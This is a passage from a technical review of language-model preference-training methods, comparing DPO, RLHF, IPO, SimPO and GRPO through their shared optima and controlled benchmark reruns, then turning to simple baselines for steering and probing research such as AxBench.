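For example, suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal model weights the two probabilities by $e^{10}$ and $e^{9}$, so the first response becomes $e$ times as likely as the second, and their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Computing rewards from these probabilities, as $\beta$ times the log-ratio, gives 0.038 for the first response and −0.062 for the second. The difference is 0.1, the same as the original reward gap. Both values are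 lower than the true rewards by $\beta\log Z$, which is about 0.962. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this shift is harmless, because adding the same amount to every response's reward changes neither people's predicted choices nor the optimal model.

DPO reaches the same answer from the choices alone. A reward gap of 0.1 means people pick the first response 52.5% of the time. With many such choices in the data, the DPO loss is lowest at $z=0.1$, which again gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

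The proof therefore shows that RLHF and DPO share an optimum, but not that they share a gradient, since RLHF generates new responses as it trains and DPO trains on a fixed set. In one experiment in the DPO paper, DPO got a higher reward than PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, at the same distance from the reference model, so PPO must not have reached the shared optimum.

### One template and what it leaves out

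Other researchers soon proposed different loss functions of the same $z$. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups them into one family with loss $f(z)$ for some convex function $f$. In the table, "push" is how strongly a training step raises $z$, and a negative push lowers it.

| Method | Loss $f(z)$ | Push at $z=0$ | Push at $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$ | 0.5 | 0.12 |
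| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | $(z-\tfrac12)^2$ | 1 | −3 |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), template form | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 | 0 |

All three losses start by making the preferred response relatively more likely. DPO then keeps increasing $z$, ever more weakly, while SLiC stops once $z$ reaches 1 and IPO reduces $z$ if it exceeds one half. The difference matters most when everyone prefers the same response. DPO's loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as $z$ grows, while IPO's is still lowest at one half. The methods therefore belong to one family but have different optima. Their assumptions also differ, since IPO and SLiC, as *Cal-DPO* (2024) points out, don't require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

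Tang and colleagues' framework also provides a measure of the differences. Near $z=0$, any smooth $f$ is roughly the sum of a constant, a linear term that favors the preferred response, and a squared term that restrains the change. The linear and squared terms are $-\tfrac12 z$ and $\tfrac18 z^2$ for DPO, and $-z$ and $z^2$ for IPO. Relative to the linear term, the squared term is therefore four times as strong in IPO as in DPO.

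Notation can make one method look like several. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives IPO a target of 1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it a target of ½, and *Cal-DPO* leaves $\beta$ out of the log-ratio and sets the target to $1/(2\beta)$. The last two losses differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. The version with a target of 1 is the same loss with $\beta$ scaled differently, so a setting of 0.2 there corresponds to 0.1 in the others. Copying a value of $\beta$ from one paper to another without checking the notation can therefore train a different model.

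The template can also hide real differences. The version of SLiC for human feedback, SLiC-HF, has this loss in *3D-Properties* (2024):

$$\max\left(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\right)-\eta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $\delta$ is a margin and $\eta$ is a weight. The first term has no reference model. The second term, which the template drops, directly raises the probability of the preferred response. *RePO* (2025) also describes a separate regularization term. The template's "SLiC" keeps the shape of the original loss but replaces much of the rest.

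It can also mislead readers about which method came first. *AMaPO* (2025) repeats a description of SLiC as a variation of DPO that uses hinge loss (the bent-line function in the table). But SLiC-HF came out shortly before DPO, in May 2023, so if either is a variation of the other, it is DPO. DPO's link to the RLHF objective and its use of a reference model are real additions, so it isn't a relabeled SLiC-HF.

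SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) fits the template less well still. It uses DPO's outer function but changes what goes inside:

$$-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length $|y|$, requires a margin $\gamma$, and has no reference model. Raheja and Pochhi list it as an instance of the template, but no choice of $f$ can remove the reference model from $z$. This difference affects how pairs are weighted from the first training step. DPO normally starts with the model equal to the reference, so $z$ is 0 for every pair and all pairs get the same weight, whereas SimPO gives more weight to pairs on which the model already favors the wrong response.

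Other members of the wider group need different data. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single responses that people have marked good or bad. ODPO, a version of DPO with an offset, uses scores from an external reward model to set a margin for each pair.

Membership in the family is therefore weak evidence that a method is relabeled, much as it was for evolution strategies. Raheja and Pochhi credit the template to Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, while *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits Tang and colleagues.

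### GRPO and DPO

GRPO belongs to a different branch of post-training, in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, first posted in 2025, argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the responses in a group are correct, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

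| Group size | Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

In GRPO, all correct responses in a group share one advantage value, and all incorrect ones share another. Wu and colleagues use this to rewrite GRPO's update as $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ times the difference between the average gradient for the correct responses and the average for the incorrect ones. DPO's update is $\beta\operatorname{sigmoid}(-z)$ times the difference between the gradient for the preferred response and the gradient for the other. Both losses are "contrastive" by the paper's definition, which requires a positive part minus a negative part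 and allows almost any multipliers.

That definition is broad enough to include a method that raises the probability of every preferred response and lowers the probability of every rejected one, with no weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that such a method could make a language model produce useless text. Since the multipliers can determine whether training works, a result that ignores them shows only that GRPO and DPO belong to the same broad family of methods.

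The match is much closer in one case, where the model writes two responses, one right and one wrong, and DPO and GRPO both train on this pair, starting from the reference model. Leaving aside GRPO's adjustment for length, GRPO's first update is ½ times the contrast and DPO's is $\beta/2$ times the same contrast, so a suitable learning rate makes them identical. The updates soon differ, because DPO's multiplier shrinks as the model learns the pair and has fallen by about three quarters when $z$ reaches 2. GRPO draws new responses and gives the next mixed pair the same weight as the first.

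Wu and colleagues tested their view by training with smaller groups. If the contrast between responses is what matters, GRPO should work with two responses per prompt, rather than the many that researchers had assumed it needs to estimate how hard the prompt is. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with groups of 2 and of 16, keeping 512 responses in each batch. On five benchmarks, groups of 2 reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

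The percentage compares final scores, which include what the model could already do before training. One of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, started at 65.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark and reached 74.4% with groups of two and 76.0% with groups of sixteen. Groups of two therefore achieved 98% of the final score that groups of sixteen did, but only 85% of the improvement. For a Qwen model that started at 31.8%, they achieved 97.5% of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that small groups can save a lot of computing with a modest loss in accuracy. It is less relevant to DPO, since both arms used GRPO.

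With two responses per prompt and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's advantage is one reward minus the other, which is exactly the RLOO advantage from the 2019 paper on short tours. Wu and colleagues show that, averaged over many pairs, this advantage lacks the extra weight that ordinary GRPO gives to very easy and very hard prompts. The two-response version is therefore more closely related to RLOO than to DPO.

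### Three algorithms and one standard deviation

The multiplier in Wu and colleagues' formula is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* builds on this quantity. For $k$ correct responses out of $G$, it equals

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward, as all three algorithms do, gives an update of $\sigma^2$ times the contrast between correct and incorrect responses. Dr. GRPO uses this update unchanged, while GRPO also divides by $\sigma$, which leaves $\sigma$ times the contrast. When eight of sixteen responses are correct, the multipliers are 0.25 for Dr. GRPO and 0.5 for GRPO. When only one is correct, they are 0.059 and 0.242. The evenly split group therefore counts about four times as much as the group with one correct response under Dr. GRPO, but only about twice as much under GRPO.

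DAPO discards groups with $\sigma=0$ and samples more prompts to replace them. Those groups would have contributed nothing, so the rule leaves GRPO's update for any one group unchanged, but it increases the number of useful groups in each batch. The effect can be large. Using a Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, the paper estimates that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect.

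With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The paper credits this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Under GRPO, a small gain on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time. Both objectives are highest when the model always solves every prompt. A model that can't do that has to give up some success on some prompts to gain it on others, and the best trade-off differs between the two objectives.

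In a simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. The simulation used no language model and represented each prompt as a single adjustable number. Part of the gap may come from step size, because $\sigma$ is at most one half, which makes GRPO's steps at least twice as large at the same learning rate. The identity is exact for rewards of 0 or 1 on the first update after sampling. Later updates on the same batch are subject to limits on how far the model can move, which the analysis leaves out.

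### When DPO and RLHF part

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence behind DPO holds only under a condition that practitioners often violate. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other, and let $\Delta r$ be the reward gap. The RLHF optimum then satisfies

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

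Their condition is that $\delta^*$ be positive for every pair in the data, meaning that the optimal model is more likely to write the response people preferred. This condition can easily fail. In the earlier example, suppose that the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The RLHF optimum raises that to only 0.40, because raising it further would add more to the penalty than to the reward, so the model still writes the worse response 60% of the time. According to their theorem, DPO has a different goal from RLHF in such cases, since its loss keeps falling as the better response becomes more likely.

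The theorem is wrong as stated. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, 52.5% of the labels for this pair favor one response and 47.5% favor the other. The DPO loss then has its minimum at $z=0.1$ whatever the reference model. In this example, that gives probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, which is also the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues get a different answer because their proof that the condition is necessary includes each pair with a label in only one direction. With labels like that, the DPO loss has no minimum even when the condition holds. Their proof that the condition is sufficient needs labels in both directions. Elsewhere in the appendix, they give DPO the same optimum as RLHF without any condition.

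But the one-sided labels in the flawed half of the proof are common in practice. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, for example, has a single label for each pair. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and colleagues, who found that DPO's implied rewards tend toward infinity and that even preferred responses often end up with almost no probability. In principle RLHF has the same weakness, because it fits its reward model to the same labels with the same formula. But a separate reward model may generalize differently from one pair to another. Yang and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that DPO's implicit reward model performs much worse on unfamiliar data than a separate one does.

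The paper also found that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta=0.1$, its condition failed for 45.5% of pairs in a widely used dataset. For those pairs, even perfect RLHF would leave the model more likely to write the response that people liked less. The term $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged 0.20, while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably reflects length, since a long response has a lower total probability than a short one. Yang and colleagues' fix, which adds a margin to DPO's loss, beat DPO in their tests, but their main comparison has no model trained with RLHF, so it can't show where DPO and RLHF diverge.

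DPO and RLHF can also give different results when the data have gaps. Suppose there is a third response that nobody has rated and the reference model almost never writes. One model writes the two rated responses 73% and 27% of the time. Another writes them 0.73% and 0.27% of the time and the unrated one 99% of the time. The DPO loss is the same for both because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the rated responses. RLHF would penalize the second model heavily because its penalty covers everything the model writes. Raheja and Pochhi report a related theorem by Song and colleagues. To be sure of finding the best model, methods like DPO need data that cover the responses of every candidate model, while methods that generate new responses need data that cover only those of the best one.

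### Equivalences stated openly and found later

Rafailov and colleagues write in their introduction that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". DPO was a new procedure for optimizing an old objective, and readers knew from the start which earlier findings might apply. Inventors who announce and prove that their method shares an optimum with an existing one are making a contribution rather than relabeling a technique.

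Different researchers later found many other connections. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reinterprets two recent algorithms, Online Policy Mirror Descent and Asymmetric REINFORCE, as the much older REINFORCE loss with added regularization. This gives practitioners a reason to test the regularization by itself. It doesn't show that either algorithm was relabeled, because the regularization may change the updates in ways that retuning REINFORCE could not.

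Papers that prove equivalences can also repeat one another. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (July 2026) presents its identity as its main result. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already derived the formula for $\sigma$ and shown that dropping the division shrinks the advantages about threefold when one response in eight is correct. The January 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper also contained the central step, writing GRPO's objective as $\sigma$ times a contrast between correct and incorrect responses. The July paper acknowledges an earlier reading of GRPO as a preference objective, and it adds a calculation of how many responses each prompt needs. A prompt that the model solves half the time needs 11 responses to get 95% of the training signal that a very large group would give, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

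## Rerunning preference-training methods under identical conditions

A proof can show that two methods share an optimum, but researchers have to run both to find out how much their remaining differences matter in training. Most papers that propose a preference-training method include such a comparison, but readers can't safely combine results from different papers, because one team may have started from a stronger model or used better preference data. As with the metaphor-based optimizers, inventors often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and two implementations of the same algorithm can behave differently. If one paper reports a gain of three points over DPO and another reports five, the second may just have used a weaker version of DPO. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, complained that research on DPO lacked systematic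 comparison.

A controlled rerun removes as many of these differences as possible. Researchers train every method on the same model and data, with the same code, and score the results the same way.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one codebase, where adding a method requires only a new loss function. The study made about 240 training runs with instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training used the 7,473 practice problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and the main test used its 1,319 test problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers. The study took about 235 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $705, so most research groups could afford small-scale comparisons of this kind.

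In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each with different seeds. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
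| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Li concludes that no variant significantly outperforms DPO and that SimPO is significantly worse.

### Correcting for 19 tests

At the usual threshold of 0.05, nineteen comparisons between equally good methods give about one false positive on average, since $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. They are not quite independent here, because they all use the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every variant would look better against DPO than it is.

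Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here giving $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even when the tests are related. Four variants differ significantly from DPO before the correction (ORPO and DPOP do better, AlphaPO and SimPO do worse), but only SimPO still differs significantly after it. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, also leaves only SimPO.

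But a stricter threshold also makes real differences easier to miss. ORPO's gain of 4.1 points over DPO is large for this field. The averages and standard deviations in the study imply an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points, which widens to about −2 to 10 after the correction. ORPO could therefore be anywhere from no better than DPO to a great deal better.

Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting any effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. This can't be right, since ORPO's gain was 2.48 standard deviations and still missed the threshold. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is about 20% by a standard calculation, even without the correction. Li also puts the effect of the loss function at about one point, although 11 of the 19 variants differed from DPO by more than two points. It is fair to conclude that the experiment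 didn't show any variant to be better, but not that the variants make no difference.

### A fault in the seeds

After the first experiments, Li discovered that changing the seed often had no effect. The software component that orders the training examples uses seed 0 by default, and Li's code had not passed it a different one, so repeated runs produced identical models. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, but DPO's average accuracy was 49.1%, down from 51.2% in the original single run, and SimPO's was 38.7%, down from 43.4%.

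The fault's effect on the 100-run experiment is less clear. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 methods, all five seeds ended with the same loss, which suggests that each method's five runs were copies of one another. Yet the accuracy table shows variation between seeds for every method, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The p-values depend heavily on this variation. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in the 100-run experiment but 0.61 in the three corrected runs.

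The corrected runs also make the loss function look more important. IPO averaged 3.2 points higher than DPO, and its worst run (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%). With only three runs each, this difference would miss the 0.0026 threshold, but it is hard to dismiss as noise.

### Shared settings are not always fair

Li used the same learning rate for all the main methods and $\beta = 0.1$ for all the preference methods, rather than tuning each method separately. Identical values don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same value can have different effects in different losses. SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response, so $\beta$ multiplies a much smaller quantity than it does in DPO.

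With $\beta = 0.1$ and Li's margin of $\gamma = 0.5$, the model reaches SimPO's target only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the preferred response than for the other. The preferred response's tokens would then typically be $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely. The push on a pair falls only from 0.62 when the two averages are equal to 0.50 at the target. SimPO therefore keeps pushing on pairs that the model has already learned, and it has no reference model to limit the effect. This probably explains part of its poor result at 1.5B, though not in any simple way, because SimPO did well at 7B with the same settings.

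Sharing a codebase doesn't guarantee that every method in it works properly. A 1.5B-parameter model scored 31.2% before this training and 5.2% after training with CISPO. Li describes the result as a pathological failure and reports that the program could no longer compute a valid KL divergence. A collapse this complete suggests a bug or an unsuitable setting, but a less obvious bug would just make a method look mediocre.

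### The reversal at 7B

The study's most surprising result is that SimPO, the worst preference method at 1.5B, came first at 7B. Li scored the answers under a strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, and a flexible rule, which also accepts one found elsewhere in the response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example solutions.

| Method at 7B | Strict accuracy (%) | Flexible accuracy (%) |
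|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO ranks first under the strict rule but fourth under the flexible one, where DPO ranks first. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to this change in ranking, but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B may also be due to chance. The correction to the seeds did not cover the 7B models, so each method effectively had one run, and two DPO runs at 3B differed by four points. The 7B models also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights to save computing resources. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3B, but did not have the hardware to check at 7B.

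Formatting had an even larger effect at 3B. Before training, the model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT raised its strict score to 18.0% but lowered its flexible score to 44.3%. A reader who saw only the strict scores would think the model had improved at mathematics.

The methods scored nearly the same on other tests. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.5 apart on MATH, a harder set of problems. The gap was also about 0.5 points on the average of three general reasoning benchmarks. Li did not test whether the models refused harmful requests or told the truth, so the study gives no direct evidence about which variant makes a model safer.

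### Comparisons that tuned each method

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026, first posted in 2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared eight preference methods after tuning each one. For the main comparisons, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method. They used 3B and 8B Llama models and a 7B Mistral model, and mostly tested how well the models followed instructions.

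Two of the eight methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined supervised training and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran them as separate stages, as DPO does. This raised ORPO's win rate on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. DPO's lead of nearly nine points over the original ORPO therefore came mostly from the training schedule.

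They also gave ORPO and ASFT a $\beta$ setting, which neither had before. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points. Li argues that tuning is unlikely to overturn the finding about DPO variants, but that is hard to assume when tuning can have an effect this large.

After tuning, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons on the summarization task, and ASFT won 87%. Differences appeared on harder tasks with the 8B model, depending on whether the methods were pairwise or pointwise, a distinction that researchers had largely overlooked. The pairwise methods, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, have losses that depend only on the gap between the scores of the two responses. The other four are pointwise and push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On the ArenaHard benchmark, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0%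 and 21.5% and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether this was chance by considering all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. The division into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the most extreme result, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The same pattern appeared with Mistral, while the results for the 3B model were mixed. The type of score, either the ratio to a reference model (as in DPO) or the odds of writing the response (as in ORPO), made no consistent difference. This weakens the case for papers that present a new type of score as their main contribution.

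In this study, SimPO scored 21.5% on ArenaHard and DPO scored 19.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Tuned SimPO is therefore at least competitive with DPO at this size, and its 11.5-point deficit in Li's experiment is weak evidence about the method in general.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all using a single 2B model. The algorithms included RLHF methods such as PPO and direct methods such as DPO. The researchers consulted the algorithms' inventors, then tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm. One of the two tasks used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people chose the more helpful and less harmful of two responses.

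They measured how often each trained model beat the model from before preference training, according to a 7B judge model.

| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries (%) | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about seven points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right only 70% of the time, so the results can't show whether DPO or GRPO performs better. But IPO's drop of 18 points between tasks is too large to be sampling error, and someone who had tested it only on summaries would have recommended it for both tasks. The helpfulness and harmlessness task is the closest any of these comparisons comes to testing safety, but its win rate combines the two qualities, and a model could score well by improving only one.

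### The precedent in image generation

Machine-learning researchers had been through something similar with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN paper in 2014, researchers proposed many new loss functions for the two networks.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GANs using essentially the same network design. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each GAN on each of four datasets, then retrained the best combination 50 times with different seeds. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

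| GAN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most GANs reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found no evidence that any consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original paper. The newer methods did better in the table than that summary suggests. WGAN had a better average on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on MNIST, and WGAN GP was far ahead on CelebA but far behind on MNIST. One argument against WGAN was that it was harder to tune. Its settings chosen on one dataset worked less well on the others, while those for the original GAN also worked well on the others.

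Lucic and colleagues found that a weaker GAN with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget, so the best score alone doesn't show which algorithm is better. They recommended reporting how scores are distributed for a fixed amount of tuning. Five years later, *StudioGAN* (2022), a larger benchmark, was still identifying practices that led to unfair evaluation of GANs.

Li cites the GAN study as a parallel, but the two support different conclusions. Lucic and colleagues found that scores converged after extensive tuning. Li did not tune the variants, so the DPO experiment shows only how they perform with particular settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues' work is a closer parallel.

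### Shared objectives and different scores

At 1.5B parameters, a version of GRPO averaged 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO averaged 49.1%. Li takes this gap as partly contradicting Wu and colleagues' argument that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. But that argument covers only the contrast between good and bad responses that the two methods share. Wu and colleagues attributed the remaining differences mainly to the data, since GRPO trains online, on fresh responses, while DPO normally trains offline.

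*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result. If rewards are right-or-wrong and there is no limit on how far one update can move the model, both methods push the model in the same direction on any given pair. They can still push by different amounts, and in practice they train on different pairs.

The choice of pairs can even change DPO's optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) defines this optimum for a given distribution of sampled responses. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, that distribution doesn't affect the optimum, provided it covers every response. Otherwise DPO can't fit every preference exactly, and it fits the most frequent pairs best. A checker that always prefers correct answers can't fit the formula exactly, because the formula always leaves some chance of the opposite choice.

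Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of fresh responses in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8B Llama model with DPO and varied how often the latest version of the model replaced the one generating responses. They also trained the model with GRPO.

| Training method | Accuracy on Math500 (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
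| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, stored responses | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new generator every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new generator every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, new generator every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The mathematics and instruction-following results from Lanchantin and colleagues come from separate training runs. On mathematics, GRPO beat DPO with stored responses by 4.4 points, but the gap disappeared when DPO, like GRPO, used fresh responses. DPO reached 58.9% even when the generator was updated only every 100 steps. The margins of error for mathematics come from sampling many answers from each trained model, not from repeating the training, so the small differences between the online methods mean little. The comparison by Spangher and colleagues also fits the explanation that fresh responses close the gap, since their version of DPO collected new preferences during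 training and performed about as well as GRPO.

Fresh data is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap in Li's study, but the two methods also differed in other ways. GRPO had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, while DPO's loss includes one implicitly. GRPO also used about 2.8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 0.33 for DPO. GRPO did not lead in every comparison, as DPO was 1.5 points ahead at 0.5B and the two 1.5B models were within 0.1 points of each other on MATH.

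In the same study, Li labels the variant ODPO "Online DPO", but the label is probably a mistake. ODPO usually means DPO with an offset, and Li groups the DPO variants with the methods that learn from stored pairs. The variants' runs also took less than half an hour on one GPU, while GRPO needed about 84 minutes on two. ODPO's score of 48.4%, slightly below plain DPO, therefore probably doesn't count against the explanation. The codebase does include a separate online DPO method. Running it on the 1.5B model, with the same problems and the same number of generated responses as GRPO, would show how much of the 8.9-point gap comes from the algorithm itself.

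## Testing steering, probing and unlearning against simple baselines

Research on steering, probing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) often lacks a natural reference point like the one DPO provides for preference-training methods. A paper might compare a new way of steering with similar ones, or only with the unmodified model, without testing a prompt that asks for the behavior, which most developers would try first. This kind of weak validation, baseline neglect, resembles the habit of testing animal-themed optimizers only against each other. Two other simple baselines are fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the desired behavior, and the linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations.

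A badly written prompt can mislead readers almost as much as a missing one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which Li and colleagues intervened on a model's internals to make it better at classifying sentiment. They tried the intervention with four prompts. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall when the model misses cases or raises false alarms.

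| Prompt | Prompt alone | With intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| T2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
| T3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| T4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

The best prompt alone scored higher than the worst prompt with the intervention. Higher starting scores leave less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference in gains, since the intervention closed 68% of the distance to a perfect score with the first prompt and only 22% with the fourth. The intervention still added three points to the best prompt, so it may be worth using, but a paper that tested only the first prompt would have reported a gain twelve times as large.

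Nobody seems to have counted how many safety papers include simple baselines. The closest work is *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), which systematically collected papers on steering and related methods up to August 2024 and compared those methods with alternatives, but it covers only that family. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists baseline comparisons as one of four things missing from evaluations of steering, but doesn't report how often they are missing.

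### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on each of two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model toward it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, small open models that can follow instructions. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a language model's labels for the features of existing SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses.

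For detection, each method scores every passage on how strongly the concept is present. Some test passages are deliberately hard because they use a related word in another sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while the researchers use each method to work the concept into its answers. Another language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

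$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

and is zero if any grade is zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. An answer that raves about the bridge but ignores the question therefore fails. Stronger steering tends to cause exactly this, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
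|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the concept in an instruction | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
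| SAE | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Learns weights that separate the two kinds of text | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model and counts words in the text | 0.91 | | |

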